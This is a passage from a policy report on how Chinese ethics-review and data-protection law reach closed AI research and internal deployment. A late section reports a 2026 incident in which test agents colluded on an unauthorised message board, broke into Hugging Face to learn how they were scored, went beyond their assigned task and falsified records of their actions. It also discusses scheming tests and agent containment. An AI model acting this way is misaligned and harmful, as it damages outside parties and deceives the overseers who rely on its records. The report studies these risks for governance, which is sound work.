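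The reviewers also choose the procedure. Two committee members could approve the project under a simplified procedure if they thought its risks were no greater than those of daily life. That would be hard to defend for a model near the frontier, but no rule excludes such models from the simplified procedure, and the reviewers may know the project team well.

It is harder to decide whether the model belongs on the list. A capable language model can write thousands of persuasive messages in an hour, which looks like an ability to mobilise opinion. The company could argue that the model has no such ability while only the company's engineers use it. The wording supports the broader reading, because the list covers the development of models with this ability, and development happens before there is an audience. However, the Chinese text requires both an ability to mobilise opinion and an ability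 to guide social consciousness, so a company could claim that a coding model lacks at least one. Article 5 of the 2023 rules leaves this decision, too, to the organisation's own committee.

If the committee decides that the model is on the list, the company applies to the provincial authorities and cannot use the Article 26 waiver. Two reviews of up to 30 days each would delay the start by about two months, after which the company would register the project and check it every six months. If the committee decides otherwise, the company can begin after the first approval, without having to show a government expert the plan.

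Training may then produce abilities that nobody expected. The project leader must promptly report any change in the ethical risks, but also decides whether they have changed. With follow-up checks 12 months apart, the company could train a model, start using it and begin work on its successor before the next scheduled check. The company also has some freedom to decide what counts as a single project, so it could treat each new version as a separate activity that needs its own application, or as a minor change to the plan that the committee has already approved.

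Two companies with the same plan could therefore read the rules differently, and both readings could be reasonable. One might spend two months on reviews and answer to a provincial panel, while the other might never submit an application.

### Cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks

Article 2 is broad enough to cover the most serious dangers people associate with frontier models. A model that helps someone make a pathogen threatens life and health, and one that breaks into hospital networks threatens public order as well. A committee that took these dangers seriously could refuse the project or demand changes.

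The criteria also partly address loss of control. Reviewers must consider whether users can guide a system and intervene in it, and whether the team has an emergency plan. A committee could therefore ask how engineers would stop an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, if it began to act outside its instructions. But the rules do not mention models that behave differently when being tested or that try to avoid being shut down.

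The list for expert re-examination is narrower. Its third item could cover some autonomous agents, especially since the Chinese word for safety (安全) also means security. A company developing an agent to defend a power grid against hackers would struggle to argue that the agent was outside the list. It is much less natural to describe a general-purpose model as a decision-making system for risky situations just because it is good at hacking.

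Biological risk has an even weaker connection to the list. The separate 2023 list covers research on synthesising new species that could greatly affect human life. A biologist who used a language model in that research would need expert re-examination because of the biology, but the company that trained the model would not need it.

The officials who introduced the system seem to have had other problems in mind. MIIT's explanation gives algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as examples of growing ethical risks. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) mentions discrimination and emotional dependence. Most of these harms happen to people who use a product or are affected by its decisions.

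MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology could close much of this gap without rewriting the rules, because Article 21 lets them work with other departments to change the list as needed. For example, they could add general-purpose models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but they had not done so as of the 2026 text.

### What changed after the August 2025 draft

MIIT published a draft for comment in August 2025, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated in *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The final text differs from the draft in several ways that matter for research.

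| Subject | August 2025 draft | 2026 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a committee | Organisations with the necessary means | Organisations that Article 4 of the 2023 Ethics Measures obliges to have one |
| Risks in the application | Those of intended use, misuse and abuse | Those of the expected application |
| Review criteria | Five, without a separate one for privacy | Six, including privacy |
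| Service centres | No rule against doing both reviews of a project | May not do both reviews of a project |
| Statutes named for penalties | The Law on Scientific and Technological Progress | That law, the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law |
| List for expert re-examination | Three kinds of AI development | The same three |

The change to the application matters most for frontier models. Much of the concern about cyber and biological risk is about misuse, in which someone does harm with a model built for ordinary purposes. Under the draft, every applicant would have had to assess this risk. Under the final text, applicants have to assess the risks of the use they expect. A committee can still raise misuse, and a thorough developer will include it, but an applicant who leaves it out has a better excuse than under the draft.

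The draft's duty to set up an ethics committee was probably stricter for the richest developers than the final version. The draft would have excused organisations that lacked the means to run a committee, which a large AI company could hardly have claimed. Under the final text, the same company can argue that it needs no committee because its research is not sensitive, while a small laboratory doing sensitive research is not excused for lacking the means.

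Other changes strengthened the system. A service centre can no longer re-examine its own decision, which would have defeated the purpose of a second review. Reviewers must also consider privacy separately.

### Penalties and self-review

The 2026 rules are mandatory, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "trial guideline". Their articles set out what organisations "shall" do, and the 2023 rules list punishable violations, including starting a project without the required approval, going beyond what the committee approved and falsifying documents.

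But neither set of rules contains a fine or any other specific penalty of its own. The ministries issued both by notice, which is less formal than the ministerial order used for the Interim Measures. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, such notices cannot create penalties, which is probably why both sets refer to other laws.

Article 32 of the 2026 rules names four statutes. Three of them, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, can lead to heavy fines, but only for breaches of the duties they impose. A company that handled its data lawfully but failed to apply for an ethics review would not obviously have broken any of the three.

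That leaves the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, under which the authorities can order an organisation to correct unethical research, take back public funding and confiscate illegal gains. In serious cases they can also publicise the violation and bar those responsible from publicly funded projects for a time. These penalties matter more to a university laboratory that depends on state grants than to a company that trains a model with its own money and earns nothing from it directly. The company could also argue that the statute punishes unethical research, and that missing a review does not by itself make the research unethical.

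Under Article 49 of the 2023 rules, organisations also have the main responsibility for investigating their own violations. If the organisation or its head is under suspicion, the department above it investigates, or the provincial science and technology authorities do if no such department exists. Employees and outsiders can report violations to the organisation or to the government. If a closed laboratory skips an ethics review, officials may be most likely to hear of it through an employee's complaint.

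Self-review lets a company use its own experts, who understand its systems and can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. To protect the committee's independence, the rules require it to have some outside members and a way of handling conflicts of interest, and require the organisation to give it the staff, office space and funding it needs. But the company appoints the committee and pays for it, and if the committee refuses approval, the company could lose a model on which its business depends.

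Medicine has had much more practice with ethics committees, but Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University says in 张's *AI与伦理* (2026) that their ability varies between institutions and that members are not always familiar with new technologies. Liu recommends that committees include specialists or at least hire independent advisers, and warns researchers against following the rules only in form. Liu was talking about medical research, but AI committees probably have the same problems, because they are newer and their subject changes faster.

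Lawyers and scholars also differ on how much the 2026 rules have added. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) says the rules turn abstract principles into procedural requirements that organisations can carry out and others can check. But in November 2026 Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said that ethical principles still lack concrete standards of measurement, which makes them hard to apply (reported in 刘, 2026, *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*).

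These judgements are compatible. An inspector can check whether five members attended a meeting and decided within 30 days. Checking whether they were right to call a model controllable is much harder, because the rules give no test for controllability.

### The 2026 pilot and the record of enforcement

On 9 May 2026 MIIT announced a pilot programme to put the new rules into practice. It ran from 1 June to 30 November in provinces with national pilot zones for AI, and each province could nominate one or two cities. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) describes the programme as requiring companies and research institutions to review their AI activities.

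*MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, reports that the cities were to build committees and service centres, try out the review procedure and collect cases of ethical risk in a database. They were also to help write more than five standards. Provincial authorities had to set up procedures for expert re-examination and carry out at least three re-examinations, and the ministries would use the findings to help update the list. MIIT checked progress every month and promised successful regions publicity, favourable policies and funding.

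Three expert reviews in six months is a modest target. The 2023 Ethics Measures made expert re-examination compulsory for the same three kinds of AI development from December 2023. If provinces with national AI pilot zones still needed to set up the procedure in mid-2026, they had probably carried out few re-examinations in the intervening two and a half years. The target also looks small compared with the number of generative AI services that developers file with the CAC each year, although many of those services may qualify for the waiver.

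Some organisations have responded, including the social networking company Soul, which set up an AI ethics and governance committee in June 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). Soul has a public app and many young users, so it had reasons to do this that a closed laboratory would not have. In August, 新京报's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026) reported that, according to MIIT, several cities were carrying out ethics review and related services.

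Better evidence would be the numbers of registered AI committees, projects they had refused or changed, and organisations that authorities had punished for avoiding review. The government should be able to compile at least the first figure, because committees have to register and report every year, but neither set of rules requires it to publish any of these figures. The pilot cities must also submit summary reports to MIIT, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026, days after the programme ended.

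## The case that existing law covers research: data security and personal information

Data law gives stronger support than ethics review to the view that Chinese law already supervises AI research. The main duties come from statutes with large fines, and a laboratory cannot exempt itself by deciding its project is harmless. The duties apply from the moment it collects the data, even if nobody outside the laboratory uses the model.

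Two statutes from 2021 matter most. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) protects the people described by data. The Data Security Law covers all data and adds duties for "important data", meaning data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or the public interest. Both laws cover training because they regulate the "handling" of data, which includes collecting, storing, using and processing it.

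### Research is not a legal basis

Under Article 3, the PIPL applies to anyone who handles people's information in mainland China, whether or not those people are Chinese citizens. Even a developer with only foreign customers has to follow it when training on personal information in China.

An organisation needs a legal basis before it handles anyone's information. Article 13 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) contains seven:

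- the person's consent
- a contract with the person, or staff management under lawful workplace rules
- a duty imposed by law
- a public health emergency, or an urgent threat to life, health or property
- news reporting and similar activities in the public interest
- reasonable use of information that is already lawfully public
- other circumstances that laws or administrative regulations provide for

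The list includes neither scientific research nor "legitimate interest", a basis in EU data protection law that can let an organisation act without consent when its interests outweigh the effect on the person. The item on news reporting contains an open-ended "etc." (等) in the Chinese text, so a university could argue that it covers research. However, the examples before the "etc." are journalism and the scrutiny of public affairs, which have little in common with a training run. The last item offers a cleaner solution because the State Council could use it to create a basis for research by regulation, without amending the statute.

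The law's exemptions don't help researchers much either. Article 72 exempts people who handle information for personal or family affairs, which might cover training a small model on family photographs but hardly scraping strangers' profiles. It also leaves official statistics and archives to other laws that address them. It has no exemption for universities or for models that stay in-house.

A developer will therefore usually need consent to use information that is not public. If it collected the information for another purpose, such as running a shopping app, Article 14 requires new consent. Zhang (2024), in *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究*, accepts that non-public information in training data still needs consent, but argues for a looser reading of the rules limiting the purposes for which it can be used. Zhang also proposes that developers who have met the regulators' requirements should be able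 to use this as a defence against claims for damages. These proposals would make little sense if the PIPL did not already apply to training.

Lin (2025), in *我国 AI 训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, lists regulatory policy as one reason China has too little good training data. Lin recommends easier entry for data, stricter control of what comes out (宽进严出), and more detailed rules on personal information. These proposals are not current law, but they would bring data law closer to the thinking behind the research exemption.

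### Information that is already public

Developers of large language models rely heavily on text from the open internet. Article 27 of the PIPL lets them handle, within a "reasonable scope", personal information that people have published themselves or that others have lawfully published. They must stop if the person concerned clearly refuses, and they need that person's consent if the handling has a major effect on the person's rights and interests.

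In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court applied this rule to training in *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*. Under item 6 of these Opinions, such training generally does not infringe a person's rights in their information, subject to the same two limits. To decide what is reasonable, judges should consider whether the model needs the information for its function, how sensitive it is, and what use the person could have expected when publishing it. For example, a lawyer who lists their work history on a firm's website can expect strangers to read and copy it, while someone who describes a miscarriage to a support group probably expects a much smaller audience.

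*技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (People's Court Daily, 2026) reports that judges had found "reasonable scope" difficult to apply, and that a member of the court's adjudication committee wanted companies and courts to take more care with personal information. However, the Opinions guide judges in lawsuits and do not determine how the CAC should use its power to fine.

The right to refuse is hard to use because few people know which laboratories have copied their posts, and a laboratory with no product gives them no reason to ask. Wang (2026), in *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径*, describes this difficulty and proposes that developers disclose their training data once an application reaches the market. This would help people affected by a chatbot, but not people whose posts were used to train a model that is never released.

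Sensitive information is the least settled part. Article 28 defines it as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. This includes health, biometric and financial information, religious belief, a person's movements, and all information about children under 14. Handling it requires a specific purpose, real necessity and strict protection. Article 29 also requires "separate consent", given for that particular use rather than as part of a general agreement.

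You (2026), a lawyer writing in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子*, describes two ways to treat faces and voices that are already public. Under the first, they are biometric information, so training on them always needs separate consent. Under the second, whether they are sensitive depends on the setting, so a photograph used to verify someone's identity is sensitive but an ordinary holiday photograph is not. The lawyer thinks the Supreme People's Court prefers the second reading but could not say so openly because of the statute, and expects developers to keep quiet about their training data as a result.

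Developers also have an argument under Article 13, which waives the PIPL's other consent requirements when a legal basis other than consent applies. One such basis is that the information is already public, so Article 13, read literally, would remove the need for separate consent as well. But that basis covers only handling "in accordance with this Law", which brings back the Article 27 rule requiring consent when the handling has a major effect on the individual. A cautious developer would leave medical and biometric data out of a scraped dataset, though filtering billions of pages for it is a large job.

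### Anonymised data and trained models

The simplest way to avoid the PIPL is to anonymise the data, since Article 4 excludes anonymised information. People often confuse this with de-identification, but Article 73 sets a stricter standard for anonymisation (*Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021). De-identified data only has to be unable to identify anyone without additional information, whereas anonymised data cannot identify anyone at all and the process cannot be reversed.

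A hospital that replaces names with code numbers and keeps the key has only de-identified its records, so the PIPL still applies. Deleting the key may not be enough to anonymize them if a rare disease, a small town and an admission date together identify one patient. Doctors' notes are especially difficult to anonymize because they contain details that standard filters are not designed to catch.

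Neither statute settles whether a trained model contains personal information. Language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data word for word, so a model might hold a patient's record in a form that a skilled user could extract. This matters when someone withdraws consent. Under Article 15, the withdrawal does not make earlier handling unlawful, but Article 47 requires the organisation to delete the information. If deletion is technically difficult, the organisation must stop handling the information except to store and protect it. Removing a record's influence from a finished model is much harder than removing the record from a dataset, and a strict reading could require the developer to stop using the model. Zhang accepts that technical realities limit what people can demand here.

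### Assessments, inspections and fines

Article 55 requires an impact assessment before an organisation handles sensitive information, gives personal information to another organisation, sends it abroad, or does anything else with a major effect on individuals. The organisation must assess whether its purpose and methods are lawful and necessary, what could happen to the people concerned, and whether its safeguards match the risk. It must keep the report for at least three years but does not have to send it to the government.

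Article 63, however, allows regulators to question people, copy records, inspect premises and examine equipment. If they find evidence that equipment was used to handle personal information illegally, they can seal or confiscate it with written approval from the head of their department. The CAC can therefore inspect how a laboratory handles personal information even if the Interim Measures exempt that laboratory.

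For ordinary violations, the authorities order corrections and confiscate unlawful income, and they can fine an organisation up to 1 million yuan if it refuses to comply. In serious cases, Article 66 raises the maximum to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual revenue. The people directly responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan each and temporarily banned from senior positions. The 5 percent limit would matter more to a large technology company, and the 50 million yuan limit to a university with modest revenue.

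Individuals can also sue. Under Article 69, they have to show that the handling infringed their rights and harmed them, but the organisation then has to prove that it was not at fault. The Supreme People's Court's Opinions leave that burden in place, because item 3 applies the ordinary fault rule only where no statute provides otherwise.

### Important data and research into data technology

The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, in electronic or other form, which is broad enough to include a model's weights as well as its training data. Article 27, in DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), requires everyone who handles data to have a security management system, train staff and take suitable technical measures. An exempt laboratory therefore probably has a legal duty to protect its weights from theft. But the law sets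 no specific standard for weights, so a start-up and a frontier developer could take very different precautions and both call them suitable.

Article 21 sorts data into grades by its importance and the damage its loss or misuse could cause. Regions and ministries list important data in catalogues. A stricter category, core data, covers matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy. An organisation that handles important data must name the people and the department responsible for its security. Under Article 30, it must also assess the risks periodically and send its regulator a report that includes the kinds and amounts of data it holds and what it does with them.

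This is one of the few ways the government would routinely hear about a closed project. The report would go to the sector's regulator, which for medical data would normally be the health authorities. They might learn that a laboratory was using a million scans to train a model, but they would have no particular reason to ask how capable the model was.

Sending important data out of China also requires permission. Article 31 leaves the procedure to other rules, which require a CAC security assessment. The Chinese text of the law sets a maximum fine of 1 million yuan for illegal transfers and 10 million yuan in serious cases, but DigiChina's English version of Article 46 omits the higher maximum. Export controls on AI technology are separate and can apply to a model even when no data crosses the border.

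Article 28 looks the most relevant to AI research. It requires research into new data technologies to benefit economic and social development, improve people's well-being and conform to social morals and ethics. In principle, this covers what a laboratory invents as well as the data it uses. But Article 45, which sets the fines for breaches of security duties, applies to Articles 27, 29 and 30 and not to Article 28. An official could cite Article 28 to a developer but would struggle to punish anyone under it.

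### The generative AI clause in the 2025 regulations

The State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024) took effect on 1 January 2025 and fills in details that the statutes leave open. Article 19 requires network data handlers that provide generative AI services to strengthen the security of their training data and its processing, and to prevent and deal with security risks.

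Article 19 binds only those who provide services. A university that trains a model and offers it to nobody is not a provider, however large the model is. Article 7 of the Interim Measures, which also deals with training data, binds only providers too. Unlike the Interim Measures, Article 19 has no phrase limiting it to services for the mainland public, so it could reach a company that supplies a model only to business customers or only to users abroad. A company whose own staff use its model is a harder case, but people do not usually describe an employer as providing a service to itself.

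Other articles of the regulation apply to all network data handlers, including closed laboratories. Under Article 18, an organisation that uses automated tools to collect data must consider the effect on the websites it visits and must not break into them or disrupt them. Under Article 24, it must delete or anonymise any personal information that its scraper unavoidably collects without needing it or without the required consent. If neither is technically feasible, it must stop using the information. Article 28 extends some of the duties for important data to anyone who handles the personal information of more than 10 million people. A developer that trains on a large share of the Chinese internet could easily exceed that number and would then have to appoint a data security officer and a department to support them.

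### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translates a Guangming Daily article by the law professor Zou Xuegeng that quotes the first paragraph of the new Article 20. Under that paragraph, the state supports research into AI theory and algorithms, promotes training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision.

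Zou fairly describes the article's policy as building security into the whole process of innovation and development, but the paragraph assigns every task to the state. It does not require a laboratory to register a training run, test a model or report an accident. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, points out that the article sits in a chapter on support and promotion and creates no binding obligations for developers.

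A ministry that wanted to monitor frontier training could later cite Article 20 as evidence that the legislature expected this kind of supervision, but it would have to write the actual duties itself.

### A medical model with a foreign partner

Suppose a Chinese university wants to build a model that suggests diagnoses from patients' descriptions of their symptoms. It plans to scrape posts from a public health forum, obtain 20,000 patient records from a hospital and share the data with a university abroad. Nobody outside the project will use the model, so the Interim Measures do not apply. The project would need an ethics review because it uses patients' information. Data law would add the following duties.

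| Step | What the law requires | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Assess the impact before starting and keep the report for at least three years | PIPL, Articles 55 and 56 |
| Scraping the forum | Avoid breaking into or disrupting the website | Network data regulation, Article 18 |
| Selecting posts | Keep to a reasonable scope, respect refusals and obtain consent where the effect is major | PIPL, Article 27 |
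| Removing what it should not have | Delete or anonymise unnecessary or unlawfully collected personal information | Network data regulation, Article 24 |
| Obtaining hospital records | Tell patients who will receive the records and why, and obtain separate consent | PIPL, Articles 23, 29 and 30 |
| Storing the data | Control access, use measures such as encryption and train staff | PIPL, Article 51; Data Security Law, Article 27 |
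| Checking for important data | Identify and declare it; if there is any, assign responsibility and report on the risks | Data Security Law, Articles 27 and 30; network data regulation, Article 29 |
| Training | Stay within the stated purpose and audit compliance regularly | PIPL, Articles 6 and 54 |
| Sharing data abroad | Inform patients, obtain separate consent and complete a transfer procedure | PIPL, Articles 38 to 40; Data Security Law, Article 31 |
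| After a leak | Act at once and notify the authorities and, in most cases, the patients | PIPL, Article 57; Data Security Law, Article 29 |
| Withdrawal or the end of the project | Delete the information, or stop using it if deletion is too difficult | PIPL, Article 47 |

The forum posts describe illnesses, so the dispute over sensitive information that people have already disclosed applies to them even though they are public. Some posts will be about the writer's mother or child, who did not publish anything. If readers have to register to see the posts, the university can't be sure that a court would regard them as public.

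The forum's owner may also object. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), in *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, warn that unauthorised large-scale scraping can count as unfair competition if the result substantially replaces the original platform's service. A diagnostic research model probably wouldn't replace the forum, though a public chatbot that answered the same questions might. Copying the posts for training may also infringe copyright. Wang recommends using an authorised interface to obtain data in which a platform has a competitive interest.

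The hospital records are harder still, because the patients gave their information to receive treatment, and training a model is a different purpose. Some patients will refuse consent, and if the records are several years old, many others will have moved or died. The hospital could instead hire the university to process the records on its behalf, under Article 21 of the PIPL. That would avoid the need for separate consent to share the records with another organisation, but the hospital would still need a legal basis for using treatment records in training.

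Sharing the records with the foreign partner adds the most paperwork. Article 38 allows three main routes for the transfer: a CAC security assessment, certification by a specialised body, or a standard contract with the recipient. The CAC's 2024 provisions on cross-border data flows require the security assessment for anyone who sends sensitive information about more than 10,000 people abroad in a year, so sharing all 20,000 records would require one. The provisions exempt academic cooperation from the transfer procedures only if the data contains no personal information or important data. Giving the partner remote access to the records also counts as a transfer.

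The university would probably do better to leave the records on the hospital's computers. The partner could send its code to China and receive only statistics, or perhaps the trained model's weights. Whether sending the weights counts as a transfer of personal information depends on whether someone could recover patients' details from them.

### Court cases and enforcement

Chinese courts have begun to deal with personal data in training, but most of the best-known cases concern other issues. Covington's *China GenAI Litigation Update Implications for Service Providers* (2026) reports that copyright has attracted much of the attention in generative AI litigation, and identifies whether training can infringe copyright as one of the leading issues.

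The closest case on personal rights is an April 2024 ruling by the Beijing Internet Court in favor of a voice actor whose recordings a software company had used to make a text-to-speech product. A media company owned the copyright in the recordings and had passed them on. The court held that this copyright did not include permission to process the actor's voice with AI, and awarded 250,000 yuan. The actor discovered the use because the synthetic voice was circulating in public.

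Item 4 of the 2026 Opinions adopts a similar rule. It supports a person's claim when a developer has used their voice as training material without consent to generate speech that listeners can recognise as theirs. If a laboratory trains on the voice but never generates a recognisable imitation, item 4 does not clearly apply, and the speaker would have to rely on the PIPL.

The Opinions could also force developers to reveal how they trained a model. At their launch, the judge Li Jian said that developers who deny infringing copyright must give evidence about the sources of their training data and the training process (China Youth Daily, 2026, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*). But the copyright owner must first show that the model produced something substantially similar to the protected work, which outsiders can't do with a model they can't use. The court left open whether training on works without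 permission is itself unlawful, because opinions differed too much during drafting.

Datasets also lead to disputes between companies. *为创新护航 为安全划界* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes a company that spent nearly three years collecting voice data and then found part of it available for download on another company's website. The dispute was about who could profit from the dataset, not a complaint by the people whose voices it contained. In August 2025 the Supreme People's Court issued six guiding cases on data, which lower courts are expected to follow. CMS's *China’s Supreme Court releases six Guiding Cases on data rights* lists unfair competition, personal information, online accounts and unauthorised data collection among their subjects. The principles in these cases can apply to training, although the cases came from the wider data economy.

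Regulators have imposed large fines under data law. The CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan in 2022 and the academic database CNKI 50 million yuan in 2023, both for how they handled personal information in services with many users. In April 2025 it began a campaign against the misuse of AI that covered training data from illegal sources, but the campaign was aimed at AI products. Prosecutors also charged 4,739 people in 2025 in cases related to data security breaches, according to *China’s top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026). That figure covers all kinds of data crime, so it is unclear how many cases, if any, involved training.

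These examples make the duties credible but are weak evidence that anyone enforces them inside closed laboratories. Regulators and victims usually learn of a violation from an app, a leak or a recognisable output, and a laboratory with good security and no users produces none of these.

### Dangerous models and harmless data

Duties under data law depend on what data goes into a model and whether information leaks, and very little on what the model can do. A small model that predicts which patients will miss appointments uses health records, so its developer needs an impact assessment and a legal basis for every record. A much larger model trained on public code, scientific papers and synthetic data might be able to break into computer networks, yet its developer could have few duties beyond ordinary data security.

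The PIPL directly regulates one use of a finished model. Article 24 requires automated decisions about people to be transparent and fair. If a decision has a major effect on someone, they can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by a computer. This applies to a company that uses its own model to reject job applicants, even though the Interim Measures exempt that use. Article 24 protects the applicants from unfair decisions, but it doesn't address the risk that the same model could write malicious software.

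Protecting data can indirectly reduce some of the danger from a capable model. Security that protects patient records from theft may also protect the model's weights, and a developer without lawful access to dangerous biological data may be unable to train on it. But an impact assessment under Article 56 of the PIPL covers people's rights, the security risks and the safeguards for their information, so a developer could complete it properly without testing the model for dangerous abilities.

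The broadest power is in Article 24 of the Data Security Law, which provides for national security reviews of data handling that affects or may affect national security. This could cover training a frontier model, and the review decision is final. But the article does not require developers to report training above a set level of computing power or capability, so the authorities would have to find out about the training before they could review it.

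## The case that frontier training is in effect unsupervised

Critics of the research exemption can accept that ethics review and data law apply to closed laboratories, but still object that neither requires anyone to check whether a model is dangerous. A company could comply with both, train a model that can break into computer networks, and use it for months before any official learned what it could do.

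The argument has four steps:

1. No Chinese rule applies to a training run because of the computing power it uses, or to a model because of how capable it proves in tests.
2. No developer has to tell the government before it starts a large training run.
3. No binding rule requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, or to keep it contained during testing, before release.
4. The government may therefore never examine a model that its developer uses only in-house.

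### How the argument fits current law

Some Chinese rules mention what a system can do. The security assessment is for services that could mobilise people, and the list for expert re-examination in ethics review covers systems with a similar ability. But neither specifies how to measure that ability or refers to computing power. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, found that few Chinese rules were aimed at frontier AI itself. By contrast, the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

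The closest China has come to a capability trigger is a set of export controls on 23 AI technologies, which the government proposed in October 2026. The controls would cover the top-ranked models and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). If the draft becomes law, officials will need a way to decide which models are top-ranked, and they could later use it for other purposes. But the draft regulates only exports, so it would not apply to a company that trained the country's best model and kept it in China.

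China's lack of a training-compute threshold isn't necessarily a mistake. Caputo warns that such thresholds may become outdated, because some newer models improve by doing more computation when they answer a question. A Chinese rule copied from the EU's could therefore miss some of the models that worry critics most.

The claim about notification is slightly too strong. A developer never has to report a run just because it is large, but may have to for other reasons. If its ethics committee puts the project on the official list, a government panel must review it before work starts. If it holds important data, it must send its regulator periodic risk reports. Critics answer that the developer makes the first decision in both cases, and that a model trained on ordinary web text and code might require neither the review nor the reports.

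The claim about testing is better supported. An application for ethics review must describe how the team will test its system, but the developer chooses the tests. The main standard for services offered to the public, GB/T 45654-2025, is formally a recommendation. It lists 31 risks, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes as covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and the reliability of the service.

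The drafters had considered more serious dangers. Zhang and colleagues point out that a February 2024 draft told developers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. Official guidance still discusses such risks, but it is not binding.

Even less law covers containment, which means keeping a model from getting out, for example by limiting which computers an agent can reach during a test. The Data Security Law requires suitable protection for data, which probably includes a model's weights, but that duty is mainly about preventing theft. An ethics committee can ask about containment under the heading of controllability, but it doesn't have to.

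The last step, that the government "may" never examine an in-house model, is correct. The CAC could inspect the laboratory's handling of personal information, or a provincial panel could review the project, but neither has to happen.

### Why the period before release matters

Developers usually don't release their models as soon as they finish training. If they did, a check at release would catch most problems in time. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before a possible public release. The American company Anthropic, for example, made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it.

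A model can also be more dangerous inside the company than outside. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Unlike a public chatbot, which can't change the company's production systems, an internal research model might be able to read private code, run programs and start new training runs. An employee could misuse such a model or give it careless instructions, with no outside users to notice.

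A developer that uses AI to design experiments and write training code partly relies on its current model to build the next one. If the current model has a hidden flaw, the developer could carry that flaw into the next model before anybody outside the company has seen either. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, therefore recommends that companies test models for scheming (secretly pursuing aims of their own) before using them internally, not just before selling them.

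These examples come mostly from American companies. Some Chinese developers may release their models sooner, which would shorten the period in which nobody outside can examine them. But many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes such models as easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. A company can correct a chatbot on its own servers after launch, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the last good opportunity to find a problem in these models is before release.

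### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a test at OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, caused harm outside the company. OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The test involved several models, including one OpenAI had kept internal.

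Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they began looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked the platform mainly to learn how the test was scored. Their recorded reasoning shows that some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. Some also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification, all of it on a small scale, in roughly 7 percent of the records they evaluated.

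The investigation has limits. The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, looked mainly at one week of activity and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse the records. Two of the researchers work for METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third was its contractor. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models for its experiments. These limits cast little doubt on the main finding, since OpenAI itself has reported that its agents hacked the platform.

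The incident weakens the case for waiting to regulate a model until it reaches the public. The agents harmed another company while taking a test, not while serving customers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents.

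If the same thing happened at a Chinese laboratory with no public service, the Interim Measures would not apply. The law on computer crime and network security would cover the break-in, but mostly after the damage was done. An ethics committee might ask for an emergency plan beforehand, but no Chinese rule would require the laboratory to show that its test environment could contain the agents.

The incident is a good reason to adopt the critics' proposals to require containment and the reporting of accidents. It is a weaker reason to adopt their proposal to require notice of large training runs, because the date and size of a run would not have shown a ministry that the agents could reach one another during a test.

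### Three gaps in the regulation of internal deployment

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps through which a model used only inside a company can escape oversight. They studied the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, state laws in California and New York, and a US federal bill. They did not study China, so applying their categories to Chinese law is an inference.

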